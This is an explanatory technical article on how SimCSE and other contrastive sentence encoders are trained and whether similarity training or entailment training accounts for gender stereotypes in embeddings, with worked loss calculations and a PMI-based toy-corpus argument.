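# Contrastive sentence embeddings and social bias: SimCSE, similarity training and inference training

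## Sentence embeddings, textual entailment and what bias means here

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that represents the meaning of a sentence. Sentence encoders, the models that produce these vectors, place sentences with similar meanings close together, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that fit a query. Other software uses them to group texts by topic, spot duplicate questions and fetch background material for chatbots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* that at least 150 text embedding models have been released in recent years.

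Developers build most of these models by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on pairs, which moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. SimCSE, which appeared in 2021, is a simple and widely used example of this contrastive training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) still calls contrastive training the "dominant recipe" for sentence and retrieval embeddings. Commercial models now go beyond text. For example, the Google model that Choi and Duerig (2026) presented in *Gemini Embedding 2* maps text, images, video, audio and documents into a single embedding space.

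Embeddings also carry social stereotypes, and researchers disagree about why. In *Logic Against Bias*, Luo and Glass (2023) blamed training models to judge similarity, and proposed training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another instead.

### From text to vectors

Many sentence encoders start from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The model learned from this unlabelled text through two exercises that a program can generate from any corpus.

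One training task is masked-word prediction. The program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. Given "The nurse said that ___ was tired", BERT assigns a probability to each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original word. If "she" fills such gaps more often than "he" in the books and on Wikipedia, the model makes fewer errors by learning that pattern too.

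BERT's other training task is next sentence prediction (NSP). The model reads two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the corpus. It did in half the examples, and in the rest the program picked the second passage at random. The trained model is right 97% to 98% of the time. NSP gives bias researchers a ready-made score for how well two sentences go together, which they can compare with the scores of later encoders.

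BERT returns one vector per token, each with 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model. Pooling reduces these to a single sentence vector of the same length, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special marker that opens every input.

Cosine similarity then compares two such points. For embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1) give 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Only direction counts, so doubling every entry of u changes nothing.

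The standard test of whether that number tracks meaning is semantic textual similarity, a task in which people rate sentence pairs from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (the same meaning). Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) assembled a benchmark from several years of such ratings in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested raw BERT on that benchmark and six similar datasets in *Sentence-BERT*. The average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 54.8 for averaged BERT vectors and 29.2 for the opening marker's vector. Both scored below averaged GloVe vectors, an older method with one fixed vector per word, which reached 61.3. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, the same BERT architecture reached 74.9. So pretraining leaves a great deal of knowledge in BERT, but the model needs further training to arrange that knowledge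 for comparison by cosine and become a usable sentence encoder.

### Similarity and inference

A similarity model has to give a score to the sentences "The person is a nurse" and "The person is a woman". It might give 0.62, and 0.55 when "man" replaces "woman". No score on the scale is reserved for "the second sentence does not follow from the first", so a user can only rank the two scores, which puts "woman" first.

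Similarity also combines two logically distinct properties, whether two sentences are about the same subject and whether they can both be true. On the human rating scale, "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" get a 2 because they share some details, even though the birds flew in opposite directions.

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large dataset for the task, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos and asked them to write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false.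 For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave the examples of animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

Under these instructions the nurse pair is neutral, because the premise does not establish whether the person is a woman. "The person is a man" is neutral for the same reason, so an inference model can give both hypotheses the same label without favoring either gender. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) based a bias test on this in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. In their example, an accountant eats a bagel, and since "we do not know the gender of the accountant", any label but neutral is an invalid inference.

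The verdict, however, depends on how strictly one reads "entails". Luo and Glass use an older definition, on which a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is *likely* to be true when the premise is. Most nurses are women, so under that definition, read literally, the nurse sentence would come close to entailing the woman sentence. SNLI's wording, "definitely", rules that out. People also find the boundary hard to judge. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers relabel about a tenth of the pairs, agreement was lowest for neutral, the label that the case for fairness depends on. It was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

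A model may not choose the neutral label even when it is correct. An entailment classifier, the kind of model that performs NLI, computes a probability for each of the three labels and outputs the label with the highest. Dev and colleagues gave one such classifier, built on GloVe vectors, the premise that a driver owns a cabinet. For the hypothesis that a man owns a cabinet, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to entailment and 0.24 to neutral. When "woman" replaced "man", entailment fell to 0.04 and contradiction rose to 0.65, so the output changed from entailment to contradiction.

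### Reading sentences apart or together

Similarity models and entailment classifiers usually differ in architecture as well as task. A sentence encoder like SimCSE is a bi-encoder, which embeds each sentence separately and then compares the vectors. An entailment classifier built on BERT is normally a cross-encoder, which takes both sentences as one input, so each word of the premise can affect how the model processes each word of the hypothesis.

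A cross-encoder is too slow to handle a large search by itself, however fair its judgements are. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences means running the model on 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on a single graphics processor. A bi-encoder needs only 10,000 runs, which take about five seconds, plus a trivial amount of arithmetic. Matching one new question against the 40 million on the website Quora would take a cross-encoder more than 50 hours. A cross-encoder can still re-rank a short list.

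An encoder can be trained on entailment data without giving entailment judgements. Reimers and Gurevych trained a bi-encoder on NLI labels, using a small classification layer that predicted the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. After training, they dropped that layer and compared embeddings by cosine similarity. One version of SimCSE also learns from NLI pairs, by pulling the embeddings of entailing sentences together.

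### What counts as bias

"Bias" has a broad meaning in this field. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines "social bias" as any difference in how social groups are treated, or in their outcomes, that arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why.

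In the argument over similarity training, bias has a narrower meaning. It is an association between a social group and a trait or job that the sentence does not justify. For example, "The person is a nurse" does not justify a conclusion about the person's gender. A similarity model shows this bias if it systematically scores the nurse sentence closer to "woman" than to "man", and an inference model shows it if it assigns a label other than neutral. An association that matches employment statistics still counts as bias under this definition, because the definition concerns what the sentence implies about this particular person.

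Some associations with gender are part of what a word means. A model needs to know, for example, that an aunt is a woman. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *OSCaR* that removing bias can easily destroy such knowledge. An inference model built on GloVe gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch". They then applied a common debiasing method, which finds the direction in the vector space that separates "he" from "she" and removes it from every word. The probability of entailment dropped to 16%, and neutral became the most likely label. Neutral is correct for "nurse" but not for "matriarch", so a fairness test needs both kinds of word. Luo and Glass also tested whether a model links "the person is an aunt" to "the person is feminine", to avoid rewarding a model that looks fair because it guesses.

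Both research groups worked with only two genders, and both acknowledge this limitation. The tests barely cover people who are neither men nor women.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, unfairly. An encoder that associates nursing with women does representational harm even if nobody acts on its output. If an employer ranks applicants by how similar their CVs are to a job advertisement, the same association might also keep someone from getting an interview, but that effect has to be measured separately. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 named allocational harms among their motives, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.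 Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite effects that nobody had measured, for example on CV screening. Blodgett and colleagues argue that stereotyping is harmful in itself, so researchers don't need to cite such effects to justify studying it.

### The dispute and four possible sources of bias

Luo and Glass argue that language models and sentence encoders learn stereotypes because they are trained to give high scores to words and sentences that tend to occur together, and the text they learn from contains the stereotypes of the people who wrote it. They argue that a model trained on entailment labels has less reason to rely on similarity, because a sentence can entail, contradict or be neutral towards another whether or not the two look alike. Their entailment classifiers were less biased than SimCSE on most of their tests, and they concluded that the biases are "caused by the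 similarity-based learning objectives". In MIT's news report on the work, *Large language models are biased. Can logic help save them?*, Gordon (2023) quotes Luo comparing the models to people who reason "with logic rather than stereotypes when necessary".

A comparison of this sort can't easily support so strong a conclusion. SimCSE and an entailment classifier differ in their training data, their loss (the quantity that training minimizes), their architecture and the form of their output, and any of these might account for a difference in bias. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) also provides evidence against the conclusion. It trained an encoder with a contrastive similarity loss and found less gender bias than earlier debiasing methods had left. It took its pairs from NLI data, added a copy of each with the gender words swapped, and added a loss term that pushes the model to score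 both versions alike. Because of these additions, the experiment doesn't rule out that the similarity objective on its own contributes to bias, but it does show that training for similarity is compatible with reducing bias.

Bias could enter a sentence encoder at four places, and the dispute turns on how much each contributes.

The pretraining corpus is the earliest possible source of bias, because BERT learns associations from books and Wikipedia before any contrastive training. If these associations explain the stereotypes, they should be detectable in BERT itself, though they may not show up if the model compares sentences so poorly that its scores are almost random.

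Contrastive training then adds its own text or pairs. For example, the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's captions could have included stereotypes. Changing the pairs while keeping the same loss would show how much the pairs affect bias.

To test the effect of the loss, the experiment keeps the starting model and the pairs the same and changes the training objective. This is the most important comparison for testing Luo and Glass's claim, which is about the objective rather than the text.

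The scoring method, applied after training, can create or conceal a difference between two models. For example, given the nurse premise, an entailment classifier might assign "woman" probabilities of 0.15 for entailment, 0.80 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, and assign "man" 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. Both hypotheses are labelled neutral, so counting labels finds no bias. Ranking them by their probability of entailment, as one ranks sentences by cosine similarity, puts "woman" first.

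## How SimCSE trains a sentence encoder

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) presented two versions of one training method. Both start from BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, and use a contrastive loss. The unsupervised version makes positive pairs out of plain text, and the supervised version takes them from NLI datasets. When a paper tests "SimCSE", the name may refer to either version. *DiffCSE* (Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses it for the unsupervised version alone.

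### The contrastive loss

SimCSE processes its training pairs in batches. In a batch of N pairs, each sentence xᵢ has one partner, xᵢ⁺, and the partners of the other N − 1 sentences serve as its negatives. The encoder turns xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ into the embeddings hᵢ and hᵢ⁺. The loss for the pair is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all N partners in the batch, including the right one. The symbol τ (tau) is the temperature, a constant that sets how strongly differences in cosine count. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of picking the right partner out of N candidates. If the encoder could not tell the candidates apart, the fraction would be 1/N and the loss would be log N, or about 4.2 for a batch of 64. Training adjusts all of BERT's weights to bring the average loss down.

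Suppose a batch has three pairs and the temperature is 0.05, the value SimCSE uses. One sentence has a cosine of 0.95 with its partner, and of 0.90 and 0.88 with the two negatives. Dividing by 0.05 gives 19, 18 and 17.6. The partner's share of the total is e¹⁹ / (e¹⁹ + e¹⁸ + e¹⁷·⁶), which is 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. If the cosines are instead 0.90 for the partner and 0.50 and 0.30 for the negatives, the partner's share rises to 0.9997 and the loss falls to about 0.0003, even though the sentence is less similar to its partner. The loss depends only on the gaps between the cosines, so subtracting the same amount from all three would leave it unchanged.

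The slope of the loss with respect to a negative's cosine, which sets how hard training pushes that negative away, equals the negative's share of the total divided by τ. The negatives hold 38% of the total in the first case and 0.03% in the second, so the push is more than a thousand times stronger in the first. Training therefore works mostly on sentences that the encoder still confuses. *LLM2IR* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, without hard negatives, the training loss fell to 0 after the first batch. Its positive pairs were random crops of the same text, which a model can match by their overlap.

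A temperature of 1 would give losses of 1.06 and 0.80 for the two examples, so the loss would barely distinguish an uncertain encoder from a confident one. Gao and colleagues compared temperatures on the development set of STS-B, the SemEval-2017 benchmark of human similarity ratings. Supervised SimCSE's rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 86.2 at a temperature of 0.05, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1. They also used the development set to choose other settings and which saved copy of the model to keep, so scores on it are higher than on the test set, where this model reached 84.3.

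Nothing in the formula refers to truth or implication. Whoever assembles the pairs decides what counts as a match.

### The same sentence twice

For unsupervised SimCSE, Gao and colleagues took one million random sentences from English Wikipedia and ran each one through the encoder twice. The two embeddings form the positive pair. They differ slightly because dropout, a standard feature of BERT's training, sets a random 10% of the values inside the network to zero, with a new selection (the dropout mask) on each run. The other sentences in the batch supply the negatives. Training the BERT version took one pass over the million sentences, in batches of 64.

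This method did better on the STS-B development set than every alternative they tried:

| How the positive pair is made | Score |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, dropout 0.1, different masks | 82.5 |
| Same sentence with 10% of its length cropped | 77.8 |
| Same sentence with one word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| Same sentence with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| Same sentence, no dropout | 71.1 |
| Sentence and the one that follows it | 67.1 |
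| Same sentence with BERT replacing 15% of the words | 62.2 |
| Same sentence, dropout 0.1, identical masks | 43.6 |

The rows for no dropout and identical masks show why the noise matters. In both, the two runs give the same embedding, so the cosine of the positive pair is always 1 and training can't improve it. Training can then lower the loss only by pushing other sentences away, and nothing keeps sentences with similar meanings together. With different masks, the encoder has to produce nearly the same vector from two noisy copies. Too much dropout also lowers the score, which was 71.0 at a rate of 0.5.

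Chuang and colleagues give another reason why deleting or replacing words fails. Contrastive training makes an encoder insensitive to whatever differs within a positive pair. Dropout noise carries no meaning, so ignoring it is harmless. But deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an encoder that learns to ignore such edits will miss the reversal. They kept SimCSE's dropout pairs and added a second task, in which another network uses the sentence's embedding to detect which words in an edited copy are new. The average score over seven similarity datasets rose from 76.2, in their own rerun of SimCSE, to 78.5.

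Pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" would likewise train an encoder to ignore that difference. Unsupervised SimCSE has no such pairs, because both copies of a sentence contain the same pronoun. Its training text also adds little new, since BERT was already pretrained on English Wikipedia. If BERT and unsupervised SimCSE differ in bias, new text is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the loss or the way of reading out the embedding is a better candidate.

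### Entailment pairs with a similarity loss

Supervised SimCSE takes its positive pairs from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset with a broader range of texts. Gao and colleagues used 314,000 entailment pairs, such as a caption about two dogs running through a field and a sentence about animals outdoors. The resulting encoder scored 84.9 on the STS-B development set. In a comparison using 134,000 pairs of each type, training on entailment pairs gave a score of 84.1, compared with 81.8 for duplicate questions from Quora and 81.5 for two captions of the same photo. One likely reason is that the crowd workers wrote their sentences from scratch and repeated few words. Word overlap is 39% within entailment pairs and 60% within the Quora pairs.

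The final version adds contradictions as hard negatives. For each premise, the training set includes one hypothesis that a worker wrote to be false, and the loss becomes

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ],

where hⱼ⁻ is the embedding of the hypothesis that contradicts premise j. A sentence about pets on a couch is closer to the dogs in the field than a random caption is, so it takes a larger share of the denominator and produces a stronger update. The score rose from 84.9 to 86.2.

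Supervised SimCSE thus learns from NLI data with a similarity loss, which matters whenever similarity training is compared with inference training. Training moves the embeddings of two sentences closer together if one entails the other, and further apart if they contradict each other. The encoder doesn't output a label, and it can't express the direction of an entailment because cosine similarity is the same both ways. For example, "two dogs are running through a field" entails "there are animals outdoors", but the reverse is not true.

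Supervised SimCSE does not train on neutral pairs. When Gao and colleagues tested adding neutral hypotheses to the hard negatives, the score was 85.3, lower than with contradictions alone, and they left the neutral hypotheses out. The training data therefore includes no examples like the nurse and woman sentences, whose neutral relation is the basis of Luo and Glass's fairness argument.

The SimCSE paper also reports results from training on deliberately wrong pairs. Using neutral pairs as positives gave 82.9 on the STS-B development set, and using contradictions gave 77.6. Raw BERT embeddings reach only about 54 on the test set. Even allowing for the easier development set, most of the improvement remains when the encoder is trained to place contradictory sentences close together. A caption and its contradiction usually describe related scenes, and being about the same subject seems to be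 enough for much of the benchmark score.

These training details affect which comparisons can isolate a cause of bias. An entailment classifier trained on the same two datasets would still differ from supervised SimCSE in loss, architecture, output and use of neutral pairs. Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych trained to predict the SNLI and MNLI labels, is a closer match because it is also a bi-encoder built on BERT. The two versions of SimCSE share a starting model and nearly the same loss, so comparing them is a way to study the effect of the training pairs.

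### Alignment, uniformity and the narrow cone

Two measurements help explain what contrastive training does to the embeddings. Write f(x) for the embedding of sentence x, scaled to length 1, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere. Alignment is the average squared distance between the members of a positive pair:

alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖².

For vectors of length 1 this distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a pair with a cosine of 0.95 contributes 0.1. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings of random sentences x and y cover the sphere:

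uniformity = log E exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²).

Uniformity is 0 if all sentences share one embedding and close to −4 if they spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions. Lower values are better for both uniformity and alignment.

Pretrained BERT has good alignment and poor uniformity. Its embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have high cosines. This crowding partly explains the good alignment, because it puts all sentences close together, including paraphrases. Gao and colleagues tracked both measures during unsupervised training and found that uniformity improved greatly in every variant they plotted. Alignment deteriorated sharply with no dropout or identical dropout masks, but stayed steady with standard SimCSE. Training on entailment pairs improved alignment further.

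They also offered a mathematical argument for why the loss widens the cone. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the average loss approaches, apart from a constant, the sum of two terms:

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + Eₓ[ log E_y exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) ].

The first term falls as positive pairs move closer, and the second falls as random sentences move apart. Take m sentences with embeddings h₁ to hₘ. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the second term is at least

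(1/(τm²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ·hⱼ,

which is the average cosine over all pairs, divided by τ. Lowering the second term therefore lowers a ceiling on the average cosine.

The rest of the argument concerns the singular values of W, the matrix with one embedding in each row. Singular values measure how strongly the embeddings extend along each of several perpendicular directions. When the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the first singular value is large and the others are close to zero. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, the table of all pairwise cosines. These eigenvalues add up to m, the number of sentences, because each sentence has a cosine of 1 with itself. If the largest eigenvalue falls, the sum of the others must rise, and the spectrum becomes flatter.

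For example, if every pair among three sentences has a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues of their cosine similarity matrix are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If training reduces the cosines to 0.2, the eigenvalues become 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8.

Gao and colleagues connect the average cosine to the largest eigenvalue in general by citing a theorem that the sum of the entries of WWᵀ is an upper bound on its largest eigenvalue when all the entries are positive. This is weak as a proof, because the largest eigenvalue can't exceed m anyway, and the sum can't drop below m because the diagonal entries alone add up to m. In the three-sentence example, the bound falls from 8.4 to 4.2, which is still above the limit of 3. A more useful fact is that the largest eigenvalue is at least the sum of the entries divided by m. The spectrum therefore can't be flat while the average cosine is high, although a low average doesn't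 guarantee a flat spectrum. The measured spectrum is better evidence of flattening. On STS-B sentences, the singular values drop off more slowly for SimCSE than for raw BERT or Sentence-BERT.

A good encoder needs more than a flat spectrum. BERT-flow and BERT-whitening, which spread out BERT's embeddings after training, flatten the spectrum even more than SimCSE does. But they also push paraphrases apart, so they average only 66.6 and 66.3 on the seven similarity datasets, about ten points below unsupervised SimCSE.

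Neither term of the loss singles out gender or any other attribute. Spreading the embeddings could still change a bias score, because it widens differences between cosines that raw BERT compresses into a narrow band. An association that BERT learned in pretraining might then show up clearly for the first time.

### What the training adds to BERT

Gao and colleagues reported these averages over seven similarity datasets in 2021, all with the smaller version of BERT except for the GloVe word vectors:

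| Encoder | Average |
|---|---|
| BERT, average of first and last layers | 56.70 |
| GloVe, averaged word vectors | 61.32 |
| Best earlier unsupervised method (contrastive tension) | 72.05 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on NLI labels | 74.89 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE | 76.25 |
| Supervised SimCSE | 81.57 |

Supervised SimCSE reached 83.76 with the larger RoBERTa. Chuang and colleagues repeated the unsupervised experiment and got a similar score, 76.16. Small differences between papers' scores are less informative, because researchers combined the parts of each dataset in different ways. For example, supervised SimCSE's score drops from 81.57 to 80.41 if one averages the scores for the parts, weighted by size, instead of pooling all the sentence pairs.

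The gain from SimCSE is much smaller when the embeddings are used to train a classifier than when they are compared by cosine similarity. Gao and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings for seven tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Mean accuracy was 84.9% for averaged BERT vectors, 85.8% for unsupervised SimCSE and 86.5% for supervised SimCSE. BERT's embeddings therefore contained most of the information these tasks need before contrastive training, but extracting it required a trained classifier rather than cosine similarity.

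Stronger evidence comes from other languages. In *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings*, Wang, Wu and Neubig (2022) used the unsupervised method to train XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on English sentences alone. The rank correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 10.7 to 57.6 for Spanish-English pairs and from 26.2 to 48.4 for Arabic-English pairs. English sentences can't have taught the model Spanish or Arabic, so contrastive training must have rearranged knowledge that XLM-R already had. By the same reasoning, contrastive training could make stereotypes from pretraining easier to detect without adding any, though these experiments did not measure bias.

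### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models score higher than SimCSE, but their developers still use closely related losses. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) divides current multilingual models into those built on encoders like BERT and those adapted from large language models (LLMs), and describes contrastive training in both groups.

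The developers' own accounts agree. Three are by Google researchers. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Gemini embedding model, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, covers a family of open models. Microsoft (2026) announced Harrier, which ranked first on the multilingual version of MTEB, the field's main benchmark, on 6 April 2026.

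| Model | Base model | Training pairs | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding (March 2025) | Gemini | Titles and passages from a web corpus of billion scale, then queries with a right answer and a hard negative | Contrastive |
| Qwen3 Embedding (June 2025) | Qwen3 | About 150 million pairs written by a Qwen3 model, then a smaller set that includes about 12 million of them | Contrastive |
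| Harrier (2026) | Gemma 3 architecture in the largest version | Over 2 billion loosely matched examples, then over 10 million better ones, some written by GPT-5 | Contrastive, with distillation for the two smaller versions |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (May 2026) | Gemini | Noisy query-target pairs, then many examples with hard negatives, across text, code, images, audio and video | Contrastive |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (October 2026) | Gemma 4 | Query-target pairs, first in text and then across media | Distillation, then contrastive |

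The published Google and Alibaba formulas keep SimCSE's cosine similarity, temperature and logarithm. Most changes are in the denominator. Qwen3 Embedding, for example, compares each query with hard negatives, other queries and other documents. Larger sets of negatives contain some false ones, passages that would answer the query, so the formula excludes any candidate whose similarity exceeds that of the positive pair by more than 0.1. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses the same formula. Developers disagree about whether to compare queries with other queries. Lee and colleagues left these comparisons out because they lowered performance on most tasks, while Schechter Vera and colleagues included them to keep queries and documents from ending up in separate regions of the embedding space.

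Hard negatives now come mostly from search rather than from crowd workers. Lee and colleagues first trained a model without hard negatives, used it to find the passages nearest to each query, and had Gemini score how well each passage answered the query. The lowest-scoring of these passages made the best hard negatives. NVIDIA's *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) instead uses a cutoff, keeping only candidates whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, a negative must score below 0.76. A hard negative found by search resembles the query without answering it, and need not contradict anything.

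The main departure from SimCSE is distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one, the teacher. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained mostly to reproduce the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2, and its final, contrastive stage covered about 600 billion of its 2.9 trillion tokens. Schechter Vera and colleagues tested an intermediate version of the model on images, video and documents, and found that further distillation left the score at 52.3, while the contrastive stage raised it to 55.5. That stage also penalized the squared cosine between random inputs, partly because embeddings tend to form narrow cones. Since the teacher was itself trained contrastively, a student can acquire the results of similarity training before its own contrastive stage, and it may also acquire any stereotypes in the teacher's embeddings.

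Bias findings for SimCSE may not hold for these models, because the base model and the training pairs are different even where the loss is the same. A growing share of the pairs is synthetic. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of text embeddings, call data written by LLMs the core driving force of training. For Qwen3 Embedding, a retrieval model picked five candidate roles for each document from a library of user types. An LLM then chose the most suitable role and wrote a query such a person might ask. Stereotypes could enter the pairs if either model tends to match certain kinds of people with certain subjects.

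## Why similarity training could carry stereotypes from text

Luo and Glass's explanation of bias has a mathematical basis. A contrastive loss is lowest when the score for two items reflects how much more often they are paired than they would be by chance. If the training data pairs nurses with women unusually often, a model that minimizes the loss will score "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". How much this explains stereotypes in SimCSE depends on its training pairs, and the unsupervised version pairs each sentence only with itself.

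### The score that minimizes the loss

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals showed in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) that one can work out the best possible score without knowing anything about the encoder. Their loss, InfoNCE, has the same form as SimCSE's.

Take an input x and N candidates, y₁ to y_N. One candidate is the true partner of x and comes from p(y|x), the distribution of partners that x has in the training data. The other N − 1 come from p(y), the distribution of partners across the whole dataset. The loss is lowest when the share that the model assigns to each candidate equals the actual probability that this candidate is the partner. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

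P(yᵢ is the partner) = p(yᵢ|x) Π_{l≠i} p(y_l) / Σⱼ [ p(yⱼ|x) Π_{l≠j} p(y_l) ].

Dividing the top and the bottom by the product of all N probabilities p(y_l) leaves

P(yᵢ is the partner) = [ p(yᵢ|x) / p(yᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(yⱼ|x) / p(yⱼ) ].

SimCSE's share for the same candidate is exp(s(x, yᵢ)/τ) divided by the sum of such terms, where s is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. The two expressions agree if exp(s/τ) is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so the best score is

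s(x, y) = τ [ log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) + c(x) ].

The logarithm in this formula is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y. It is 0 if the two pair up as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often and negative if less often. N no longer appears in the formula, so a larger batch does not change the target.

The offset c(x) can be any number, because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores. For this reason, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out, one can't plug the learned scores directly into an estimate of mutual information. A cosine of 0.62 between the nurse sentence and the woman sentence therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the two go together more than chance predicts. The difference between two scores for the same input is more informative, because c(x) cancels:

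s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) = τ [ PMI(x, y₁) − PMI(x, y₂) ].

A bias test makes this comparison when it checks whether the nurse sentence lies closer to "woman" or to "man". If the loss is symmetric, so that the model also has to find x given y, the offset is the same for all pairs, according to *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024). Scores for different inputs can then be compared too.

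### A toy corpus

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 sentences, 50 contain "nurse", and each sentence has "she", "he" or neither. A model learns to match a job word with the pronoun from the same sentence, using pronouns from random sentences as negatives.

| Pronoun | Share of all sentences | Share of "nurse" sentences | Ratio | PMI with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 40% | 80% | 2 | +0.69 |
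| he | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The gap in PMI is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, so at SimCSE's temperature of 0.05 the best cosine for "she" is 0.07 higher than for "he". The model has learned the text's 4-to-1 ratio accurately, but a program that ranks the pronouns by score will put "she" first every time rather than four times out of five.

Because PMI divides by overall frequency, it can be higher for one pronoun even when the counts are equal. Suppose "he" appears in 60% of all sentences and "she" in 20%, and each appears in half of the sentences that mention nurses. The PMI with "nurse" is then +0.92 for "she" and −0.18 for "he". A corpus that mentions men more often overall can thus link nursing to women even if "she" is no more common than "he" in its sentences about nurses.

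BERT's masked-word prediction would produce a similar association. On the first corpus, the most accurate model would give "she" four times the probability of "he" in a sentence about a nurse. The contrastive and masked-word losses differ only in how they treat overall frequency. The toy corpus therefore gives no reason to attribute the association more to contrastive training than to the earlier pretraining.

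An entailment classifier, by contrast, has the lowest loss when its output for each premise and hypothesis matches the proportions in which annotators chose the three labels. If they always label "The person is a woman" neutral given "The person is a nurse", the best output is neutral, however often "nurse" and "she" share a sentence. This supports Luo and Glass's view that the objective matters, but it applies fully only to pairs that annotators labelled many times. For any other pair, the classifier has to generalize from what it learned in pretraining, which can bring back the association between "nurse" and "she". The association can also return if annotators wrote stereotypes into the data.

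### Which training pairs the argument covers

The derivation applies most directly to models that learn from texts people have already paired, such as neighbouring sentences, titles and their articles, or queries and the passages that answer them. If 80% of the passages that answer queries about nurses contain "she", against 40% of passages in general, containing "she" raises a passage's optimal score for such a query, as in the toy corpus. Many current embedding models start their training on such pairs.

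The choice of negatives also changes the training target, because p(y) in the formula is the distribution they come from. Suppose all the negatives for a nursing query are other passages about nurses, and 80% of these also contain "she". The ratio is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model gains nothing from the association. Hard negatives like these could in principle cancel a stereotype that random negatives would preserve, but developers mix both types, so any cancellation would be partial.

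*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the PMI argument to a family of contrastive methods, including SimCSE. It defines a positive pair as two observations close together in time. In an idealized world of discrete events, the best embedding makes the dot product of two events' vectors equal the events' PMI plus a constant.

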